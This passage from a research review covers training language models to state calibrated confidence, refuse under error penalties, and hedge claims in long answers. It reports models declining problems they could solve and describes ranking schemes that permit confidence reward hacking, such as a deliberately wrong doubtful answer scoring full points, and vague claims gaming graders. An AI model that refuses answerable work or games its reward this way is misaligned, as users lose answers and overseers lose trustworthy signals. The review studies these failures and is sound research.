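A model that declined every problem would make the right decision about 60 percent of the time, so the improvement over a useful baseline is closer to 18 points than to 39, which is still large. With the RLCR reward, wrong answers and needless refusals together made up 22 percent of responses, so the error rate was at most 22 percent. The model trained only on correctness rarely stated a confidence below 0.5, and its error rate would have been around 60 percent.

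The RLCR-type model was also more accurate than the correctness-only model on AIME24 (75.5 against 70.5 percent) and AIME25 (62.1 against 60.8). RLCR was less accurate in all fourteen comparisons described earlier, but these three tests are small, so the gaps on them are weak evidence about whether RLCR lowers accuracy by one point.

The critic had the lowest ECE on BeyondAIME without any change to the reward. However, it starts as a copy of the language model, so using it requires running a second network of the same size, as with a separate classifier.

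### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues got better control by training a separate model for each penalty *λ*, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each result below is an average over 16 responses to each of 2,538 problems. They also used these problems to choose the checkpoints, which slightly inflates the results.

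| Penalty *λ* | Threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the smallest penalty. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers per hundred and one correct answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed between two and three more wrong answers, but also 19 correct ones.

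Large penalties can stop a model from answering at all. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which the model has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, it was right 84 percent of the time. With a penalty of 10, it was right on more than 99 percent of the puzzles it answered, but with a penalty of 20, it declined to answer any of them.

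The same thing nearly happened to the model with a penalty of 10. It declined 97 percent of the easy puzzles around training step 80, but only about 10 percent by step 300. Early in training, a model is probably wrong so often that declining gives a higher average reward than answering, so it learns to decline. If it then declines every time, GRPO provides no learning signal. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves could lower this risk, though Mohamadi and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

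Refusing nearly every question can be a reasonable response to a high penalty for wrong answers, rather than a training failure. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, Qwen3-1.7B was right only half the time without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, it answered 54 percent of new questions from the set and got 59 percent of those right. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7 percent and got 87 percent of those right. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is at least 91 percent. The model could seldom reach that level, and it declined 99.6 percent of the questions.

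### How many refused questions the model could have answered

To measure excess refusal, Mohamadi and colleagues took the questions each model declined in at least half of its attempts and checked how often the model with no penalty answered them correctly.

| Task | Penalty | Questions declined | Correct answers by the model with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (2,538 problems) | 1 | 154 | 34% |
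| | 2 | 200 | 41% |
| | 5 | 321 | 55% |
| | 10 | 878 | 75% |
| MedMCQA (4,183 questions) | 1 | 2,020 | 38% |
| | 2 | 3,448 | 44% |
| | 5 | 3,958 | 48% |

Answering the 878 MATH problems declined at a penalty of 10 would have produced about 660 correct answers and 216 wrong ones. That is about 75 percent correct, compared with 88.5 percent on all the MATH problems for the model with no penalty, so the model declined harder problems more often. Declining all 878 is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but if it does only twice as much, the user is better off with the answers.

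Some refusals were excessive even given the model's own penalty. For example, the model with no penalty solved one puzzle on every attempt, but the model with a penalty of 10 declined it 72 percent of the time.

The length limit accounts for some of these refusals. For the puzzles, the researchers prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it could not reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. Before training, about 90 percent of its responses to hard puzzles exceeded that limit. In 59 percent of the 44 refusals the researchers read, the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." A model trained under such a limit may keep declining problems it could solve with more tokens.

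Grading mistakes have the same effect. On MATH, between 10 and 21 percent of the answers graded as wrong differed from the reference answer only in notation. The model lost 10 points for each of these correct answers when the penalty was set to 10.

### Refusals compared with a stated number

A refusal is easier to use than a stated confidence because the reader does not have to interpret a number. But training a model to refuse fixes the confidence threshold below which it declines to answer, so users who can tolerate more or fewer errors need a different model. Users also cannot tell an answer given at 92 percent confidence from one given at 99 percent. If the model states its confidence instead, users can choose their own threshold and still see its best guess when confidence is low.

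In theory the two approaches lead to the same decisions, since a calibrated model can decline whenever its confidence is below *λ*/(1 + *λ*). Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training one RLCR model on the same MATH problems and applying that threshold to its stated confidence. The score in the last two columns is the percentage of correct answers minus *λ* times the percentage of wrong ones.

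| Penalty | RLCR with threshold: correct / wrong | Separate models: correct / wrong | RLCR score | Separate models' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 | 88.5 / 11.4 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 | 87.6 / 6.3 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 85.8 / 6.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 81.8 / 5.2 | 51.9 | 55.7 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 2.8 | 16.7 | 35.3 |

The separate models did better at every penalty above zero, and much better at a penalty of 10. Part of their lead comes from treating the RLCR model's stated confidence as accurate. Its results at cutoffs of 67 and 83 percent are almost identical, so it hardly ever stated a confidence between them. A developer could instead use graded answers to choose the cutoff. At a penalty of 2, a cutoff of 50 percent would raise the RLCR score to 72.5 and reduce the gap from 4.4 points to about 1. At a penalty of 10, a cutoff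 of 83 percent would raise it to 22.9, which still leaves a gap of about 12 points. Training directly for refusals therefore seems most useful when the penalty for errors is very large and known in advance.

A developer with several such models can also get answers to some of the refused questions by starting with the most cautious model and passing each refused question to the next most cautious one. On MATH, this sequence of five models answered 90.0 percent of problems correctly and 10.0 percent incorrectly, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. That is only slightly better than the model with no penalty, which got 88.5 percent right with a single query. Stopping before the no-penalty model, which comes last in the sequence, gave 88.5 percent correct and 6.9 percent wrong, close to what the model with a penalty of 1 achieved alone.

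## Preference training and unearned confidence

Every reward described so far requires a way to check whether an answer is right. Most requests to a chat model have no reference answer, so developers rely on preference training, in which judges pick the better of two responses. Judges often cannot verify either response, and can then pick one because it sounds confident. In 2024, two research groups tried to remove this influence, one by correcting the reward and the other by basing the comparisons on how a listener reacts.

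### How a mild liking for assurance grows

A reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *R*(*x*, *y*). For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

where the function *σ* turns the difference in scores into a probability that judges prefer $y_c$. The loss is lowest when that probability matches how often judges really choose it, and correctness does not appear in it anywhere. Suppose two responses give the same answer, one plainly and one after "I think", and judges pick the plain one 60 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score the plain version higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even when the answer is wrong.

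Training the language model on these scores enlarges the preference. Trainers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by *β*, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. The model *π* with the highest penalised reward satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

for any two responses *a* and *b*. With *β* at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that began by writing each version half the time would end up writing the plain one 98 percent of the time. DPO has the same optimum, because it fits the same choices with a reward defined from this equation. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they move towards it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters who favour responses that agree with the user.

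There is less direct evidence about the judges. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one, but it reports no new measurement of this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links biases in preference models to patterns in their training data, so a preference for confidence could plausibly have the same origin.

### Reward models favour the surer version of the same answer

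In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy of a response above the low-confidence copy, even for rejected responses. The effect was weaker without the instruction explaining the 0–10 scale.

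A rejected response isn't always wrong, though. One of the paper's examples is a sensible paragraph on how to clean a car, followed by "Confidence: 2". A reward model is not making a mistake if it scores that response higher when the confidence number is higher.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. It compared how reward models scored a plain answer and the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models tested, including the one then leading the RewardBench2 leaderboard, scored a plain wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. So the bias that Leng and colleagues found in 2024 also appears in much newer reward models.

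Some of these reward models do connect confidence with correctness, but only weakly. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions where it also ranked that answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the leading model and zero for the oldest.

They also tried to remove the bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to stated confidence and subtracting it. This raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the leading model. Subtracting half as much left the leading model's correlation unchanged. The direction evidently carries useful information as well as the bias.

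Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores. That experiment would be worth running, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias can shift the training pressure onto others.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, one that retrains the reward model and one that leaves it unchanged. The first, PPO-M, takes the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison and makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each. The researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model to score the high-confidence version higher when the response was chosen and the low-confidence version higher when it was rejected. This requires only ordinary preference data, without reference answers.

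The second, PPO-C, removes the confidence from the response, gets a score $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average Δ of recent scores. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward in their main experiments is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5) = \Delta + 2s(\hat{r} - \Delta)$$

In the rearranged form on the right, stated confidence works like a stake in a bet that the response is better than average. With a stake of zero, the model receives Δ whatever it writes. Because the reward is linear in *s*, the best stake is always zero or the maximum, which is the same fault that absolute error has. The bet also depends on the reward model's score, and a wrong answer can easily score above average.

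The table shows results for Llama 3 8B as unweighted averages over six question sets, which the models answered without written reasoning. The last two columns show results from tests of general answer quality.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO, no confidence requested | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
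| PPO, confidence requested, original reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

On these averages, ordinary PPO lowered ECE slightly, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. The supervised model was already so overconfident that its calibration had little room to get worse. On grade-school mathematics, it was right 12 percent of the time and its ECE was 0.86, so it must have stated nearly full confidence throughout. The third row, where the biased reward model scored responses that included a confidence, is better evidence of harm because AUROC fell almost to chance. With Mistral-7B, the same change raised ECE only from 0.40 to 0.41.

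*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also found a small effect from ordinary preference training. One pass of DPO over 3,000 preference pairs raised Mistral-7B's confident errors from 1,615 to 1,641 on 22,267 questions. SimPO, a variant that doesn't compare the model with its starting version, raised them to 1,687 and lowered accuracy from 47.8 to 45.4 percent.

Both remedies lowered ECE and kept most of the general quality that PPO had added. Neither made confidence much more informative, since AUROC stayed close to 0.55. With Mistral-7B, PPO-M reduced ECE from 0.40 to 0.33 while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52. For PPO-C, raising the adjustment multiplier from 0.5 to the 2 in the formula lowered average ECE from 0.41 to 0.33, but it also lowered the Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 13.7.

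A version for DPO worked better. Leng and colleagues further trained a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through DPO, using both ordinary and confidence comparisons. ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.26, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and Arena-Hard rose from 13.4 to 15.9. Further training on the ordinary comparisons alone lowered ECE to 0.32 but did not improve AUROC, which was 0.54, so the improvement in AUROC came from the confidence comparisons.

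These results come from 2024 models. Bani-Harouni and colleagues later based the reward on whether each answer is correct. In the TriviaQA results described earlier, their approach separated right answers from wrong ones far better than PPO-M or PPO-C did.

### A listener who judges only the tone

Readers respond to an authoritative tone or a convincing detail as signs of confidence, as well as to a stated number. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on all these signs, using a "speaker" model that answers questions and a "listener" model that accepts or rejects the answers.

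The researchers sampled ten responses from Mistral-7B to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and graded them against the reference answers. They then replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder and told the listener, also Mistral-7B, to pretend it knew nothing about the world and judge the phrasing alone. They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median for the training data. An accepted response is therefore one that sounded more confident than most, and about half of all responses would be accepted regardless of the speaker's accuracy.

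Grading and acceptance together give four outcomes. The points in the table come from the instructions that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues later gave human participants. The training used only the ranking of the outcomes.

| Answer | Listener's decision | Rank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Joint best | +1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Joint best | +1 |
| Right | Rejects | Third | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst | −1 |

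Suppose the speaker's answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the listener accepts an assured response and rejects a doubtful one. An assured response earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, and a doubtful one earns 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. At a 50 percent chance, the assured response earns nothing and the doubtful one earns 0.25. The two are equal at 57 percent, so under these points the speaker should sound sure above that level and doubtful below it. (The instructions told participants to reject an answer that was less than 50 percent likely to be right, which is slightly too generous for the scoring.)

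Because of the tie for first place, a deliberately wrong answer in a doubtful tone earns a full point, more than the 0.6 for an honest attempt at 80 percent. The ranking therefore leaves room for confidence reward hacking. Fein and colleagues avoid it in their own ideal ordering by ranking a hedged right answer above a hedged wrong one.

In practice, the training pairs did little to encourage wrong answers. The ranking allows five kinds of pair in which one outcome beats another, and the researchers used 2,757 pairs of each kind for DPO. A right answer beats a wrong one in two of these kinds, and a wrong answer beats a right one in only one. After training, the Mistral model was right on 60 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 59 percent before.

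The pairs favor caution overall, since an uncertain response ranks above a confident one in two of the five kinds of pair and the reverse is true in only one.

### What the listeners accepted

The automatic test used 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. ECE and AUROC here use the listener's probability of acceptance as the confidence. The ECE excludes refusals and weights all bins equally. "Correctness only" is a version trained to prefer right answers without a listener.

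| Speaker | Training | AUROC | ECE | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 76% | 1% |
| | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 52% | 9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | None | 0.59 | 0.23 | 64% | 98% | 3% |
| | Correctness only | 0.71 | 0.11 | 70% | 56% | 9% |
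| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 70% | 83% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 30% | 13% |
| | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 35% | 12% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 40% | 33% |

LACIE made tone a much better guide to correctness for the base models. For the Llama 3 8B chat model, training only to prefer right answers worked nearly as well as LACIE, and adding the listener mainly reduced how many right answers were rejected. The Llama models were apparently trained on Mistral's responses, including its mistakes. They still improved, which fits the earlier finding that largely the same questions are hard for different models.

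After training, the models declined some questions that the original models had answered correctly. None of the training responses was a refusal, yet the trained Mistral model declined a quarter of the questions. The original model had answered a third of those correctly, so the refusals removed about 8 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. For Llama 3 70B, refusals removed about 15 right answers per 100 questions. For example, the original Mistral model correctly named "Upside Down" as the number-one single from a Diana Ross album, while the trained one replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

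The same listener supplied the training labels and the test scores, so the speakers may have learned only what that listener accepts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore showed answers from the original and trained Mistral models to five people, leaving out questions the participants knew the answer to. The participants accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the original model and 17 of 41 wrong or missing answers from the trained one. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one.

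The drop in accepted errors is large and statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a modest rise in rejected right answers. It also could not be used to measure how many right answers are lost to refusals. Both models happened to give 37 right answers in this sample, but on the 1,000 questions the trained model gave ten fewer right answers per hundred.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a more recent human study, suggests that misplaced hedges can lead people to reject right responses. Hedging only the wrong responses cut people's acceptance of them from 59 to 34 percent. When the system chose where to hedge, 69 percent of its hedges fell on wrong responses. Acceptance of the right responses it hedged fell from 87 to 49 percent, though none of the differences for self-chosen hedges was statistically significant.

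### Why a ranking does not fix the probabilities

A ranking of outcomes leaves open how much better one is than another. Give the two best LACIE outcomes a value of 1, the worst a value of 0, and a rejected right answer a value *b* somewhere between. Sounding sure then pays when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$p > pb + (1 - p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{2 - b}$$

As *b* goes from 0 to 1, this threshold rises from 50 to 100 percent. The ranking stays the same, so a speaker that starts to sound sure at 55 percent and one that starts at 95 percent can both be consistent with it.

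Even an exact threshold would separate answers into only two groups, as training for refusals does. With a threshold of 57 percent, the objective doesn't reward the speaker for making an answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct sound different from one with a 99 percent chance. PPO-M has the same limitation because it compares high scores with low ones, never 7 with 9. Either method can still produce graded confidence, because training stops before the model reaches an extreme. The levels then depend on when training stops, whereas a proper scoring rule would set them directly.

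Later papers still use preference pairs but disagree about their value. *LoVeC* (2025), which trains stated confidence in long answers, reports that GRPO with a logarithmic reward ranked statements by accuracy better than DPO did. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that a Brier reward under GRPO was weak and unstable for long answers, because sampled responses make different claims and those differences obscure the signal about confidence. It uses DPO on pairs built by correcting the confidence attached to each claim, much as Leng and colleagues changed only the score after a fixed response. Another option is to keep the listener but have it forecast the probability that an answer is right, which a trainer can score with a proper scoring rule.

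## Training calibrated hedging in long answers

A model that writes a short biography makes a dozen or more claims, and it may know some of them well and be guessing at others. One percentage at the end doesn't show the reader which are which. A person would hedge individual claims ("she was born in Leeds, probably in 1921"), and several research groups have tried to train models to do the same. They have to grade each claim separately and decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for. Both problems are much smaller when the model gives a short answer with a number.

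People disagree about what probability a hedge conveys. Two of the projects described here convert hedges into probabilities using tables based on studies of how people interpret them, and the tables differ. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses values from a 1990 study, while *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses values from a 2022 meta-analysis.

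| Hedge | 1990 study | 2022 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 20–30% |
| Possible | 30% | 40–55% |
| Likely | 75% | 55–70% |

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that readers also interpret the same word quite differently from one another. Even a perfect table of averages would therefore mislead some of them.

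It also matters whether a hedge is meant to match the facts, match the model's own uncertainty, or be useful to a reader. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "very likely" opened in 1932, where "very likely" means 85 percent. The hedge matches the facts if about 85 percent of the claims the model calls very likely are true. It matches the model's own uncertainty if about 85 percent of the model's sampled answers give 1932. It is useful if a reader who knows nothing else about the bridge can get a sensible probability for the date from the paragraph. A model that gives the same wrong date every time can match its own uncertainty but not the facts. A model that hedges accurately about the bridge's colour but leaves out the date doesn't help a reader who needed the date.

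### Steering a chatbot's tone

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a chat model with 2.7 billion parameters. It answered less than 5 percent of trivia questions correctly but sounded confident in more than a quarter of its answers.

After training on 50,000 graded answers, a small network called the calibrator used the chatbot's internal state to predict the chance that the chatbot's answer was correct. Depending on that prediction, a fine-tuned copy of the chatbot then rewrote the answer to admit ignorance, sound unsure or sound confident.

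Changing the tone without changing the answer was difficult. When the researchers first trained the copy on tone alone and asked it to sound sure, only 57 percent of the original chatbot's right answers stayed right. A second round of training, in which the copy was also given the original answer, raised this to 88 percent. The rewriting could still add new errors. When asked how many von Trapp children there are in *The Sound of Music*, both the unsure and confident versions answered eight (there are seven), but the confident version added that they included Sally Field and Johnny Depp.

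Mielke and colleagues set the cutoff for sounding sure at a predicted 37.5 percent chance of being right, to maximise the share of confident answers that were correct. People then judged the tone and correctness of the answers to 3,793 test questions.

| | Original chatbot | With the calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that sounded sure | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of these that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
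| Sure and right (approximate) | 145 | 28 |
| Sure and wrong (approximate) | 917 | 44 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The chatbot now made very few confident mistakes, but only by hedging almost everything, including most of what it got right. The measure the researchers maximised leaves out right answers that are hedged. Even telling the model to sound unsure about every question raised the share to 22 percent, because the few answers that still sounded sure were right more often. Hedging nearly everything is reasonable for a model that is wrong 95 percent of the time, but the same measure could hide a large loss of useful confidence in a model that is usually right.

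### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the forecasts that the reader makes after reading its text are calibrated. There is no scoring rule for paragraphs, but a proper scoring rule can score the reader's forecasts because they are sets of probabilities. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages on TriviaQA questions, which they reworded as requests such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is."

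The first stage teaches the model, Llama, to state its confidence. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from Llama. Claude 2 then merged the eight into one paragraph and stated a confidence for each claim based on how many of the originals made it. If six of the eight named the same book, the merged paragraph might give that book 75 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs. Because this stage doesn't use correct answers, it trains Llama to match its stated confidence to how often its own samples agree.

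Correct answers come in at the second stage, which uses PPO:

1. The model writes a paragraph in response to a request.
2. A simulated reader takes the original question and the paragraph, and lists every answer to the question that the paragraph offers.
3. The reader gives each of those answers a probability, based on the paragraph alone.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

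The reader consists of two fairly small language models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts, because calling Claude for every paragraph would have been too expensive. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, so the probabilities might not add up to 1. Without a correction, a paragraph that expressed certainty in three rival answers would score as well as one that expressed certainty in the right answer alone. The researchers therefore lower the score by five times the difference between the total probability and 1.

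One test request is about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75 percent chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15 percent, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5 percent and some other book 5 percent. *Treasure Island* is correct, and the natural logarithm of its probability, 0.75, is −0.29.

To see what the reward encourages, suppose that on questions like this the model's first choice is right 75 percent of the time, its second 15 percent and its third 10 percent. The table leaves out a constant that the researchers add to every reward. They also treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the logarithm never falls below −9.21.

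| Paragraph | First choice right | Second choice right | Third choice right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the first choice | 0 | −9.21 | −9.21 | −2.30 |
| 75, 15 and 10 percent | −0.29 | −1.90 | −2.30 | −0.73 |
| One third each | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Names no book | −14.21 | −14.21 | −14.21 | −14.21 |

The honest paragraph does best. Blanket hedging, in the third row, costs something, and refusing to name a book is disastrous.

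The reward encourages honesty less when the model may not know the right answer, because the reader can assign probability only to answers the paragraph names. Suppose the first choice is right 60 percent of the time, the second 20 percent, and the other 20 percent of the time the answer is a book the model can't name. An honest paragraph would give 60 percent, 20 percent and "20 percent that it is some other book". Writing 75 and 25 percent instead earns about 0.18 more on average, and another full point if the reader doesn't count "some other book" as an answer. The researchers' proof that their reward is strictly proper assumes a reader who can put probability on any answer. With the actual reader, the reward favours overconfidence on the questions where the model knows least. Puri and colleagues' models did something similar, making the confidences for three answers add up to 1.

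### Results with simulated and human readers

Band and colleagues tested the models on 11,313 new TriviaQA questions with Claude as the reader, and on about 1,000 with human readers. Their main baseline, in the first row, is Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning on the same training questions, with a reward for correct answers and no training in hedging. ECE and accuracy refer to the reader's top answer.

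| Model | Accuracy, Claude | ECE, Claude | Accuracy, people | ECE, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Eight samples merged by Claude | 63.7% | 0.112 | – | – |
| GPT-4, asked to give probabilities | 77.7% | 0.212 | – | – |

The gap between the first and third rows makes the method look better than it should. The researchers counted every paragraph from the baseline as 100 percent confident, so its ECE is its error rate. A model that attached "65 percent" to every main answer would have had an ECE near zero. The researchers knew this, so they plotted accuracy at each level of confidence. The trained model used a wide range of levels, and its accuracy was close to its stated confidence at most of them. They report no AUROC or Brier score,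 so we can't say how well its hedges separated right answers from wrong ones.

The second and third rows make a fairer comparison because both models hedge. Reinforcement learning reduced ECE by about a third and raised accuracy by nearly four points, whereas RLCR tended to lower accuracy slightly. The trained model also matched the results in the fourth row, where Claude merges eight fresh samples for every request, though the trained model writes only one paragraph per request.

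The human results agree closely with the simulated ones, but partly because of how the researchers chose the participants. They kept the 15 best performers on a test with unambiguous examples, and later dropped five whose labels had stopped agreeing with Claude's. They also told participants to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Band and colleagues acknowledge that most of the model's statements of confidence were percentages, so the experiment shows that people can use "75 percent" when it appears in a paragraph, but provides much less evidence about how they would use "probably".

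### Claims that the reward never checks

The reward for each paragraph depends on a single question, which the model can infer from the request. Only the first stage of training covers the paragraph's other claims.

The paragraph about tanagers shows the effect. The scored question was what type of creature a tanager is, and the model correctly answered that it is a bird. It then gave a 75 percent likelihood that tanagers are brightly coloured and was "50% sure" that they are known for their song. In its last sentence, it stated with certainty that they are colourful songbirds. A reader can't tell which claims to believe, and the reward could not correct the contradiction.

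Unscored claims can also become vague. The paragraph on *Treasure Island* ends by expressing certainty that, whichever book it is, the tale has become beloved by generations of readers. Few people would dispute that claim, but it tells them little. When Band and colleagues later graded every claim in a set of biographies, they attributed an unexpected gain in accuracy to the trained models' tendency to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A grader that counts the share of true claims will reward this tendency. Scoring each paragraph on several questions that can't be predicted from the request would discourage vagueness, because a paragraph that offers no answer scores badly.

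### A score after every sentence

*LoVeC* covers the whole answer by having the model write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model with access to evidence also scores each sentence from 0 to 10. With both scores divided by ten, and $c_i$ as the model's confidence in sentence *i* and $f_i$ as the fact-checker's score, the reward for an answer of *n* sentences is a rescaled version of

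$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[f_i \ln c_i + (1 - f_i) \ln(1 - c_i)\bigr]$$

This is the logarithmic score extended to partly correct sentences, and the best $c_i$ is the fact-checker's expected score. A 5 can therefore mean either that the sentence has an even chance of being entirely right or that it contains one claim that is certainly true and another that is certainly false.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to describe people, places and other topics taken from real chatbot conversations. After supervised fine-tuning, they continued with either GRPO or DPO. For GRPO, the fact-checker was a copy of the model itself, because using GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much. For DPO, they used GPT-4o to score the sentences once. The preferred version of each answer carried GPT-4o's scores, and the rejected version had the same sentences with random wrong scores.

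The table gives results for Llama on new topics from the same dataset, graded by GPT-4o. The rank correlation measures how well the stated scores rank sentences by accuracy. LUQ, the main baseline, samples several answers and measures how much they agree.

| Method | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted directly | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
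| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.62 |

In most of the experiments described so far, ECE fell easily and discrimination was hard to improve. Here, discrimination was easier to improve than ECE. The untrained model already had a low ECE, lower than the GRPO model's, but its scores barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. Training made the scores informative, and the trained Gemma model processed the test set about 20 times faster than LUQ did. GRPO ranked sentences slightly better than DPO when the model wrote its own answer, but DPO did better when both scored a fixed text (0.60 against 0.57).

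One comparison suggests why supervised fine-tuning came last of the three training methods. After a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model's most probable scores were, in order, 10, 9, 8 and 7, while the supervised model's were 10, 0, 1 and 4. This is only one sentence, but we would expect this pattern from a loss that penalises near misses as heavily as large errors.

A reward on confidence alone would also change what the model writes. A sentence with a 70 percent chance of being true loses 0.61 on average even when the model's confidence score is exactly right, while an obvious truth scored 10 or a deliberate falsehood scored 0 loses almost nothing. Since the reward averages over sentences, a model could raise it by padding its answer with either kind. The researchers added a separate reward for informativeness, and they report that the length and accuracy of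 the answers held up after training.

### Hedging in line with the model's own samples

Fact-checking needs evidence, which trainers lack for many subjects. Faithful uncertainty tuning, a method from Eikema and colleagues, needs only a set of questions and the model. They drew ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 questions in PopQA, a dataset that covers many obscure people and works. For each answer, they measured the share of the other nine that did not contradict it and looked up the hedge for that share in their table. Another language model worked the hedge into the answer, and they fine-tuned the original model on the results.

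Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. Each "Sydney" agrees with eight of the other nine answers, or 89 percent, which corresponds to "very likely" in the table. "Canberra" agrees with none of them, which corresponds to "impossible". The training text therefore contains nine sentences in which Sydney is very likely the capital and one in which it is impossible that Canberra is. All ten hedges match the model's samples, but they mislead the reader because the capital is Canberra.

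To make hedges reflect accuracy, a trainer would check how often answers with 89 percent agreement are right and use that rate instead of 89 percent. Steyvers and colleagues did this for numerical confidence, and calibration was much worse without it. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, also trained hedges to reflect correctness, but in words. They fine-tuned models on each model's estimated chances of being correct and report well-calibrated hedges, particularly for single-claim answers.

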